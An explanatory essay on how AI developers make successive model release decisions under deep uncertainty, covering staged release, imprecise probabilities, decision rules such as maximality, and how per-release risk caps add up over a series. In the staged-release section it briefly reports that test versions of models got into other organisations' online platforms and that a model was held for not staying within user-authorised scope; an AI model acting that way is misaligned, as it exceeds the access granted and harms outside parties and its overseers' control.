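# Sequential AI release decisions under deep uncertainty: can permissible steps add up to unacceptable risk?

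## What makes a series of AI model releases hard to judge?

Sequential release decisions are an AI developer's choices, for one model after another, about whether to release the model, to whom, and in what form. Before each decision, the developer's staff test the model and weigh what users could gain from it against what criminals or hostile states could do with it. They usually do this without probabilities they could defend to an outsider, because nobody has a long record of comparable releases from which to estimate how often disasters happen. Under this condition, called deep uncertainty, the evidence does not single out one probability for each outcome, and the list of outcomes may be incomplete.

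A series of AI release decisions might be bad overall even if each decision is sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, warns that for models anyone can download, small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable. Whether this happens depends on how the developer makes decisions without firm probabilities and which of those decisions it can reverse.

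### The steps of a release

A model is usually released in stages. The developer first trains it, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Training produces the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn a request into an answer, and whoever has the weights can run the model. The company's own staff then use it (internal use). Limited access opens it to chosen customers or partners. General access opens it to the public through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Under both limited and general access, the weights can stay on computers that the developer controls. Many developers never take the further step of publishing the weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model.

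At any of these steps the developer can hold, which means not releasing the model at that step. A hold need not be final. In late September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within the scope that users had authorised. Nearly two months later the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A developer can also interrupt training. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

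Developers can easily stop internal use of a model, but it can still cause harm while it lasts. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' online platforms. Limited access keeps most of the developer's control. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) makes the case for starting small. While a few selected customers use a hosted model, the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption and has more time to look for problems. The developer can still do this under general access, since one fix on its machines reaches every user, but a shutdown then disrupts far more people.

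Withdrawing a hosted model ends access to it but does not reverse the effects of its release. A customer who used the model to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw after their account closes. Someone may also have copied some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by groups seeking to distil its models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

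*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the release of model weights "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers but does not remove copies people have already downloaded. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and a few steps of further training can often remove the safeguards.

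This is a strong reason to go through the earlier steps first. Z.AI, a Chinese developer whose staff co-wrote that framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. But a developer that plans to stop at a reversible step may not be able to. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

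### Expected value and deep uncertainty

The standard method for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected value. The decision-maker assigns each option a number for how good it would be in each state the world might be in, multiplies each number by the probability of that state, and adds up the products:

E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω)

Here ω is a possible state, p(ω) is its probability, and f(ω) is the value of option f in that state. Suppose a release is worth +10 if defenders put the model to use faster than attackers do and −20 if attackers are faster, while holding is worth 0 either way. If the probability that defenders are faster is 0.7, the release has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1, and the developer should release. If the probability is 0.6, the expected value is 6 − 8 = −2, and the developer should hold.

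The difference between 0.6 and 0.7 reverses the decision, and there is good reason to doubt that the developer's evidence can distinguish them. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity remains uncertain, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and test results before release do not reliably predict the risk afterwards. Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, since capabilities improve faster than studies of their effects appear.

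*Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) describes a simpler case of the same problem, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one third, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities can justify both preferences by expected value, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Some later experiments found this pattern less common than its fame suggests, but people who show it are responding to a real difference between known and unknown odds.

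A set of probabilities records that difference by including every probability assignment that the evidence leaves open, rather than just one. Philosophers also call it a credal set or a representor. It is like a committee whose members each have a complete and precise opinion but disagree with one another. Because each member must be consistent, one who gives blue a probability of one half must give yellow one sixth, and a higher probability for blue requires a lower one for yellow. This link matters whenever two decisions depend on the same open question.

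When the evidence gives only a range for a probability, picking one number from that range can determine which option looks best. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. One bet is best for someone who picks a chance below 40 percent, another for a chance between 40 percent and two thirds, and a third for a chance above two thirds. The evidence favours none of these numbers, so an arbitrary pick decides the bet. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a precise judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence even for someone whose mind is perfectly clear. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*,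 notes that reflection cannot make up for missing information.

The opposing view is that people lack precise probabilities only because they lack computing power or insight into their own minds, and that an ideal reasoner would have them. This seems right for a coin of known bias, but much less so for the first model of its kind, because the developer lacks evidence, which no amount of calculation can supply. However, the endpoints of a set of probabilities are judgement calls, and someone who says "between 0.2 and 0.8" would struggle to explain why the lower end is not 0.19. A set also covers only the outcomes that someone thought to list, and new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably.

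### Permissible and best

A single probability assignment gives each option one expected value, so the options can be ranked, whereas a set of assignments gives each option a range of expected values. In the example of the attackers and defenders, if the evidence allows any probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the expected value of releasing ranges from −2 to +1, while the value of holding is 0. Releasing is better under some of these probabilities and holding is better under others, so there may be no best option.

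A decision rule can still exclude some options. An option is permissible if the rule does not exclude it, so several options may be permissible at once. Maximality, for instance, forbids an option only if one other available option has higher expected value under every probability in the set. Under this rule, both releasing and holding are permissible here. The Effective Altruism Forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains in everyday terms that people may choose any option unless they prefer another to it.

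Two permissible options need not be equally good. Suppose the developer improves the model a little, so that releasing it is worth half a point more whatever happens. The range becomes −1.5 to +1.5, and the committee is as divided as before. If releasing and holding had been equally good, the extra half point would have made releasing better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this test to distinguish indecision from indifference. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) mentions another sign of indecision that other researchers proposed, a willingness to pay a small price to postpone the choice. A company that gives up a few weeks of sales to run more tests may be undecided in this way.

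If the rule permits a release, that means only that no available alternative has ruled it out. There may still be serious doubt about whether releasing is a good idea.

### Two releases

A small example lets us follow a decision rule from one release to the next. A developer has two cybersecurity models and decides in turn whether to release each one. Release A finds undiscovered flaws in software. Release B tests whether known flaws can be exploited. Defenders and attackers can both use either model, and who gains more depends on what attackers lack. Let H be the hypothesis that attackers mainly lack undiscovered flaws to exploit, and not-H the hypothesis that they mainly lack the skill to exploit known ones.

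| Option | Value if H | Value if not-H |
|---|---|---|
| Release A (finds flaws) | −15 | +10 |
| Release B (tests known flaws) | +10 | −15 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

If H is true, release A gives attackers what they lacked. Release B then adds little that attackers could not work out themselves, but it helps defenders decide which known flaws to repair first. If H is false, attackers cannot do much with a new flaw, and release B, the testing model, gives them the skill they lack.

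The numbers are assumptions in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured anything like them. The evidence is consistent with any probability of H from 0.2 to 0.8. The value of releasing both models is the sum of their separate values, whichever hypothesis is true. This probably favors the developer, since an attacker with both models might do more damage than the sum of the damage possible with each alone. Releasing a model does not change whether H is true, an assumption Troffaes calls act-state independence. For now, the developer also learns nothing about H between the two decisions.

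In real products, one model can have both abilities, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber does. It went to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by CNA, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla rated high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 360 of those flaws were already known. Splitting the two abilities between two models is artificial, but it allows one open question to affect the two release decisions in opposite ways.

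### Three ways a series can go wrong

The clearest failure is when a developer makes a series of releases that is worse than releasing nothing under every probability in the set. The developer doesn't need to know which probability is right to see that it should have released nothing. This is a failure by the developer's own standards, since the comparison already counts the benefits of the releases. Chandler discusses a challenge of this type to sets of probabilities, which the philosopher Adam Elga raised by considering sequential choices.

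A series can also exceed a risk cap, a stated upper limit on the probability of a specified severe harm. The cap applies regardless of benefits, so a series might be better than holding under every probability in the set and still exceed a 2 percent cap because it carries a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. A series can also stay far below the cap and be worse than holding, because many modest harms outweigh its benefits. Under deep uncertainty the chance of catastrophe is a range, so whoever sets a cap has to say whether it applies to the highest probability in the set or to another one.

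A series of releases is also hard to judge because the baseline for measuring risk can shift. A developer may judge each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds relative to a baseline such as the models already available. According to Tse and colleagues, a model adds little risk if it merely replicates what is already cheap and easy to get. But once a model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds no more than 3 points on some scale of danger, and ten releases in a row add 2 points each. All ten pass, but the danger is now 20 points higher than at the start. Releases by rival companies raise the baseline in the same way.

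A moving baseline can keep the people responsible from noticing that a cap has been breached or that a path is worse than holding. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the threshold for release. But updating the baseline is not always a mistake. If a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, one company's decision to hold does not make it less available, even if that company's earlier releases helped to spread it.

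## How do small risks add up over many releases?

A developer that caps the risk of each release can still take a large risk over the series. The arithmetic is simplest if the developer knows the probabilities. Suppose each release has a probability p of leading to a specified severe harm, and the releases are independent, so how one turns out tells the developer nothing about the others. One release passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n releases all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one severe harm is the remainder:

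P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of twenty releases carries a 1 percent risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2 percent. A cap of 1 percent per release would still permit all twenty. The total is slightly below 20 × 1 percent because adding the risks counts outcomes with two harms twice. Under a total cap of 5 percent, the developer could make five of these releases (4.9 percent) but not a sixth (5.9 percent). To fit all twenty under that cap, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.26 percent.

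Suppose the developer knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 1 percent. The total over twenty releases then lies between 2.0 and 18.2 percent. The two ends of the range are less than one percentage point apart for a single release, but more than 16 points apart after twenty. The developer can make only five releases if it applies the 5 percent cap to the highest probability in the set, but 51 if it applies the cap to the lowest.

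### Common causes and interactions

These totals are correct only if the risks are independent, and AI releases often share their dangers. Suppose all twenty models give criminals the same kind of help. If that help is exactly what criminals lack, every release leads to severe harm, and otherwise none does. If the probability that they lack it is 1 percent, each release carries a 1 percent risk, but the chance of at least one severe harm is also 1 percent, however many releases the developer makes.

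Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that society's defences are weak, and that a release can cause severe harm only if they are. With weak defences, each release has a 10 percent chance of causing such harm. Each release therefore again carries a 1 percent risk overall, and the total risk over 20 releases is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 8.8 percent.

| How the twenty risks of 1 percent are related | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms |
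|---|---|---|
| No two harms can occur together | 20% | 0.2 |
| Independent | 18.2% | 0.2 |
| Partly shared cause (weak defences) | 8.8% | 0.2 |
| One fact decides all | 1% | 0.2 |

The average number of harms is the same in every row. A shared cause lowers the chance of any harm occurring but raises the number of harms when some do occur. If a single catastrophe would be irreparable, only the first column of numbers matters, and a shared cause reduces the risk. But the last row may be the worst for a society that could recover from one attack but not from twenty at once.

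The first and last rows are also the lower and upper limits, because the total risk is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of the risks, however they are related. If a developer does not know how the releases are related or where p lies between 0.1 and 1 percent, it can conclude only that the total over twenty releases is between 0.1 and 20 percent. But it can keep the total within a cap without assuming independence. Twenty releases at 0.25 percent each cannot exceed 5 percent in total, and assuming independence would raise the allowance per release only to 0.256 percent.

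All this assumes that each release's risk already takes the other releases into account. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if she cuts both. Each cut is safe when judged alone. AI models might interact in a similar way. Suppose the flaw-finding model and the flaw-testing model each carry a 1 percent risk alone, and an attacker who combines them adds a separate 5 percent risk. The total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or 6.9 percent, compared with 2.0 percent under the formula for independent releases. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If each pair added an independent risk of 0.1 percent, the total for the series would rise from 18.2 to 32.4 percent.

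A more general formula covers these cases:

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

For example, r₂ is the probability of a severe harm that the second release makes possible, given that the first is already out and causes no such harm itself. Harm from combining two models counts toward the later model's risk. A developer that tests a new model by itself is estimating a different probability, which may be too low, or too high if an earlier release helped defenders repair flaws that the new model could have exploited.

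### When two permissible acts are forbidden together

The same arithmetic arises for absolute moral prohibitions, which no amount of benefit can override. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) with the example of a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is starting the avalanche on purpose. Anyone who holds that killing an innocent person is always wrong must then say how sure the rescuer has to be of the skier's guilt before shooting.

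Since nobody is ever certain, a natural rule is that the rescuer may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some threshold, say 5 percent. Suppose there are two skiers, each threatening a different group and each with an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. The rescuer may shoot either one. But shooting both carries a 7.8 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the same threshold forbids shooting both.

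Huemer argues that this violates a plausible principle. If each of two acts is acceptable whether or not one performs the other, then performing both should be acceptable. The bomb case is consistent with this principle because cutting the red wire is not acceptable once the blue one is cut. A risk cap has the same structure as the threshold because it applies regardless of benefits. If a developer applies the same cap to single releases and to the whole series, it will permit two releases separately but forbid them together.

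One response is to apply the risk cap to the whole series of releases, so that an earlier release can make a later one impermissible. Huemer rejects this because the same rule would force criminal courts to close. Suppose a country tolerates a 5 percent risk of punishing an innocent person and convicts only defendants whose chance of innocence is a thousandth of that. This seems extremely cautious, but after 1,026 convictions the total risk of having punished at least one innocent person passes 5 percent.

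The objection seems weaker for AI releases. A legal system can accept some wrongful convictions because a society needs courts, and it can correct some of them. If the severe harm is a catastrophe from which a society may not recover, the society cannot accept it as routine. A developer also makes far fewer releases than a country makes convictions.

Huemer's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that it is unclear whose acts count towards the total. If a jury must count the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If it counts only its own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence may need 99 percent certainty in its next case, while another jury would need only 95 percent. AI companies face the same choice. If five companies each keep to their own 5 percent cap, they can together run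 a risk of 22.6 percent. If they share one cap, one careless company can use up the allowance of the other four.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute limits. A severe harm gets a large but finite weight, and a 1 percent chance of it counts for 1 percent of that weight. The developer releases a model if its benefits outweigh this expected harm. Since expected harms add up just as benefits do, two worthwhile releases with separate effects are also worthwhile together. But someone has to choose the weight of a catastrophe and estimate its probability for each release, and the developer often has no defensible estimate. The rule also sets no limit on the total risk. After 300 releases whose benefits each justify an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 95 percent.

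### Whose risk counts

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, 2008) defend the threshold against Jackson and Smith. They argue that it avoids the paradox if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own risk of being killed while innocent, so neither can object to the combined risk of 7.8 percent.

This reply works best where each act endangers a different person. Huemer points out that the paradox returns if two acts endanger the same person. He also argues that a limit on each person's risk can lead to terrible decisions. Under a 10 percent limit, a soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant, but he may fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, picked at random, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 percent.

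Successive releases of widely available AI models expose much the same people to risk, though each person's share may be tiny. Suppose each release carries a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and each of the world's 8 billion people is equally likely to be a victim. Each release then gives a person about a one in 80 million chance of dying. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. That limit would permit 80 such releases in a year, which together carry a 55 percent chance of at least one attack if the risks are independent. Regulators often set a separate limit for events that kill many people at once, and this example suggests AI would need one too.

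### Splitting one release into five

Any limit on single acts also raises the question of what counts as one act. The problem is clearest in the debate over the de minimis principle, the principle that people may ignore a small enough risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, report an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, made up of a 1 in 20,000 chance for each of two types. If the owner may ignore any risk below 1 in 15,000, she may ignore the risk of each type separately but not the combined risk.

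In an earlier paper, *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Lundgren and Stefánsson turned this into a dilemma. In their example, a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one in a million chance of dying. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is 0.1 percent, and the town council might ignore it. If the councils of 5,000 such towns do the same, the chance of at least one death across them is over 99 percent. To avoid this, someone has to judge the risk for the whole population over the long run, including the effects of chemicals that regulators have yet to approve. Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that anyone could do that.

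They criticize leaving small risks out of a decision altogether, which differs from weighing a risk and accepting it. But a cap on the risk of each release has the same weakness. Suppose a developer plans one large release with a 4 percent risk, but the cap is 1 percent, so the developer can't release it. The developer then divides the new abilities among five smaller models with independent risks of 0.81 percent each. All five pass, but the combined risk is still 4 percent. If attackers can combine the models, the later ones should count as riskier, but tests of each model alone would miss the added risk.

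In a staged release, the developer will stop if the news is bad, so the later stages are less likely to go ahead in the cases where they would do most harm. Splitting a release can resemble this, but it does not reduce the risk if the developer intends to make all five releases whatever happens.

Martin Smith answers the asbestos puzzle by judging small risks on how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. Finding either type of asbestos is then no more normal than finding the more normal of the two, so dividing the risk by type does not change how it is judged. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that some abnormal outcomes are likely or very severe. Extreme levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels. Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines possible changes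 to his theory. However, it is unclear what the normal outcome would be for the first AI model of its kind.

A simpler remedy is to give each part of a release a proportionally smaller limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launches once had separate risk limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. When regulators replaced these with a combined limit, they set it at 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old limits. By the same logic, if a release is divided into fifths, each should get a fifth of the cap, or 0.2 percent. But this works only if someone knows in advance how many parts there will be.

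*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends another remedy, which is to state the tolerable risk per unit of time, such as a maximum chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. A developer then gains nothing by splitting a release into parts within the same year. But it can still spread the parts over several years, and a 1 percent risk every year comes to 9.6 percent over a decade.

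Limits per unit of activity are looser still. Under US aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one such failure is 9.5 percent over 100 million hours of flying, and it rises with more flying.

### Risk thresholds for AI

When Koessler and colleagues published their proposal in June 2024, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Some had capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold limits the risk itself, for example how much a system may raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage.

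Koessler and colleagues proposed that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace how particular abilities could lead to harm, and set capability thresholds where the estimated risk would otherwise exceed that limit. It would base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests can measure a model's abilities more reliably than anyone can estimate its risk. Risk thresholds would inform those decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improved.

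One argument for setting the limit early is that a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit, because the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country.

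The proposal left open how to treat repeated releases. Koessler and colleagues suggested that a period of 12 months might suit the business cycle, but noted that developing a biological weapon could take several years. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, they generally preferred to limit marginal risk, but said it was unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier systems. If it did, the baseline could rise with each release.

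The idea of risk thresholds has since spread more widely than actual numerical thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the AI developers' industry body, covers risk thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice calls for clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk that signatories identify. Even if each risk has its own threshold, the risks still add up. If three independent kinds of harm each have a 5 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 14.3 percent.

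*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 166 experts from autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that AI needs several types of threshold, but also that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit.

Developers have been slow to set measurable limits in their published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25 percent on defining risk tolerances, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, February 2026) still listed setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept among the areas with unresolved problems.

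## What does maximality permit, and when does adding an option change the answer?

Maximality compares options in pairs. With M for the set of probabilities, it forbids an option f if some other available option g satisfies

E_p(g) > E_p(f) for every p in M.

Maximality rules out f only if a single rival beats it under all the probabilities. It is not enough for one rival to beat f under some of them and another to beat it under the rest.

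According to Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), the word "maximal" comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who used it in 1970 for collective choices. The statistician Peter Walley applied it to sets of probabilities in 1991. Walley also excluded any option if another is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. As a comparison by Troffaes shows, Walley's definition differs slightly from the one above, but the difference matters only if some probability in the set gives no chance to the states where the other option is better.

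For release A, the flaw-finding model, let p be the probability of H, the hypothesis that attackers mainly lack undiscovered flaws. The expected value of the release is

E_p(A) = −15p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 25p.

The evidence is consistent with any p from 0.2 to 0.8, so this value ranges from +5 at p = 0.2 to −10 at p = 0.8. Releasing is better than holding if p is below 0.4 and worse if p is above 0.4. Neither option is better for every p in this range, so both are permissible.

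New evidence changes which options are permissible only if it moves the whole set to one side of 0.4. If the developer learned that p lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the release would be worth between −2.5 and −10, and maximality would forbid it. If the developer learned that p lies between 0.2 and 0.35, the release would be worth at least +1.25, and maximality would forbid holding. But if the developer learned only that p is at most 0.6, the release's worst expected value would improve from −10 to −5 and both options would stay permissible.

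### A stricter rule

E-admissibility, which Levi proposed in 1974, permits an option only if at least one probability in the set makes it as good as every alternative. It always agrees with maximality when there are two options, but may disagree when there are three.

Suppose someone can take a sure 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if H is true, or a bet that pays 1 if H is false, and the evidence allows the probability of H, p, to be anything from 0 to 1. The bets have expected values of p and 1 − p. The bet on H is no better than the sure 0.4 if p is 0.4 or less, and the bet against H is no better if p is 0.6 or more. Neither bet beats the sure 0.4 under every probability, so maximality permits taking it. But whatever p is, at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more, so the sure 0.4 is never the best of the three and E-admissibility forbids it.

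As defined in *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020), maximality permits an option if, for each rival, some probability supports the option over that rival. The probability can differ between rivals. E-admissibility requires the same probability to support the option against all of them, so every option it permits is also permissible under maximality.

Which bet is best depends on which probability in the set is used, but the sure 0.4 is never best. Levi thinks this is a decisive reason against choosing it. He compares choosing an option that is not best under any probability one still takes seriously to judging a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

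He also objects that maximality discards information. If the sure amount rises from 0.4 to 0.6, it becomes the best option for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. This difference seems important, and E-admissibility reflects it by forbidding the sure 0.4 but permitting the sure 0.6. Maximality permits both, because it rules out an option only when a single alternative beats it for every p. Levi had once allowed the weaker rule in special cases, but gave that up after criticism from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

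Walley replied that people can usually choose at random. Someone who tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two bets has an expected value of 0.5 whether or not H is true. This beats the sure 0.4 under every probability, so maximality forbids the sure 0.4 as well. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) explain in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* that the two rules always agree if every such random choice is available. Levi answers that such choices are the exception, and that if they were always available, nobody would ever face just two options. A release committee would probably struggle to defend using a coin toss to decide whether to publish a model.

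E-admissibility, the stricter rule, can forbid the more cautious option. Suppose releases A and B were each worth +15 in the good case and −10 in the bad case, instead of +10 and −15, and the developer had the staff to support only one of them. Each release would then be worth between −5 and +10 depending on p, with A worth most when B is worth least. Whatever p is, at least one of them is worth +2.5 or more, so holding is never best. E-admissibility therefore forbids holding, and the developer must release one of the models without knowing which one is dangerous. Maximality permits holding because neither release is better than holding for every value of p.

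Levi would accept this result, because under every probability in the developer's set, some release is better than waiting. For the same reason, I would hesitate to call it reckless. But a developer that can't tell which model is dangerous has an understandable reason to wait, and only maximality permits waiting.

Jansen and colleagues propose a compromise. Like maximality, their criterion lets different probabilities support an option against different rivals, but only if those probabilities are close together. The sure 0.4 does at least as well as the bet on H when p is at most 0.4, and at least as well as the other bet when p is at least 0.6. Someone may therefore take it only if they tolerate a gap of at least 0.2. The developer must decide how large a gap to tolerate.

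### Three conditions under one name

Several conditions are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and a rule can satisfy some while violating others, so critics who object that a rule violates independence may mean different things. Levi uses three that Sen distinguished. In the table, a menu is the list of available options.

| Condition | What it requires | Maximality | E-admissibility |
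|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | An option that is permissible on a long menu is also permissible on any shorter menu that includes it | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Beta | If two options are both permissible on a short menu, a longer menu permits both or neither | Violates | Violates |
| Gamma | An option that is permissible on each of several menus is also permissible on the menu that combines them | Satisfies | Violates |

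A person who maximises expected value under a single probability satisfies all three. Maximality satisfies alpha because if nothing on a long menu beats an option, nothing on a shorter menu drawn from it does either. It satisfies gamma because if no option on either of two menus beats f throughout, no option on the combined menu does.

E-admissibility satisfies alpha too, since a probability that makes an option best on a long menu also makes it best on a shorter one. But it violates gamma, because the sure 0.4 is permissible when offered with either bet alone but not when offered with both.

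Even alpha can fail if the developer adds a tie-breaker. Levi allows choosing the E-admissible option whose lowest expected value is highest. Take the two releases worth +15 or −10. If only release A is available, the developer holds, because holding is worth 0 and the release's expected value could be as low as −5. If release B is also available, E-admissibility excludes holding, and the developer may release A. With maximality and the same tie-breaker, the developer would hold in both cases.

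### Adding monitored access

Beta is the condition that matters most for a release committee using maximality. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing has an expected value between −6 and +4, depending on the probability used, and holding has a value of 0. Neither option is better under every probability, so maximality permits both.

Someone then suggests monitored access, in which customers use the model on the developer's computers and staff watch for misuse. Suppose that, under every probability, this is worth exactly 1 more than publishing.

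| Option | Highest expected value | Lowest expected value | Menu of two | Menu of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | +4 | −6 | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Monitored access | +5 | −5 | Not available | Permissible |

Monitored access beats publishing under every probability, so maximality now forbids publishing, which it permitted on the short menu. Holding is still permissible, because monitored access could be worth −5 and so does not beat holding under every probability. E-admissibility gives the same answers.

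The committee can see this only by comparing the options under each probability in turn, because the two ranges, +4 to −6 and +5 to −5, overlap almost completely. Interval dominance, a weaker rule that Troffaes describes, would still permit publishing because it excludes an option only if that option's whole range lies below another's.

Adding monitored access rules out publishing but not holding, because it is better only than publishing. The committee has learned nothing new about how publishing and holding compare, and neither is better than the other on either menu.

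Beta would be a reasonable requirement if publishing and holding were equally good. Here they are only unranked, so the extra point for monitored access doesn't settle whether any release is better than holding.

Every way for a rule to satisfy beta in this case has a drawback. The rule could keep permitting publishing, even though monitored access is better whatever the true probabilities are. It could forbid holding as well as publishing, even though holding might be 5 points better than monitored access. Or it could rank publishing against holding from the start, which the evidence does not support. Levi attributes failures of these conditions to the lack of a complete ranking. In this example that seems right, and a person with incomplete preferences should violate beta.

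In practice, what a release committee may approve depends on which options it is shown. The committee may approve publishing if staff present only publishing and holding, but not if they also present monitored access. Someone who wants the weights published therefore has a reason to leave monitored access off the list, and the committee could apply its rule correctly without noticing the omission.

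Because maximality satisfies alpha, adding options to a menu can make a permissible option impermissible, but never the reverse. A committee that leaves options out therefore risks permitting a release that would be impermissible on the longer menu. The options most worth adding are close variants of the proposed release, such as the same model with fewer customers or a later date. They depend on mostly the same unknowns as the release, so one of them is more likely to be better under every probability function being considered. An unrelated project will usually be better under some and worse under others.

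Adding an option can also make the answer less cautious. Suppose the developer could give the model to a few vetted defenders, and this were worth +0.5 under every probability. Maximality would then forbid holding. If monitored access were not available, publishing would still be permissible, because it might be worth +4.

The committee also has to decide which options count as available. Monitored access is not available to a company with no staff to do the monitoring, and if hiring them takes six months, the option's value should reflect that delay. But a company could make an option unavailable by never preparing it. A committee that asks for alternatives only once the model is finished may find that publishing and holding are the only options left.

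### Does maximality permit too much?

Monitored access ruled out publishing because monitored access was better under every probability in the set. Suppose instead that publishing were better by 0.01 under one probability, perhaps because outside researchers can study published weights more freely, and much worse under all the others. Maximality would then once again permit publishing.

The 2026 essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes this objection using an action whose expected value ranges from just below zero to a million. Maximality permits doing nothing instead. But if a little new evidence moves the lower end just above zero, doing nothing becomes forbidden. A tiny change at the lower end therefore decides the verdict, however large the upper end is.

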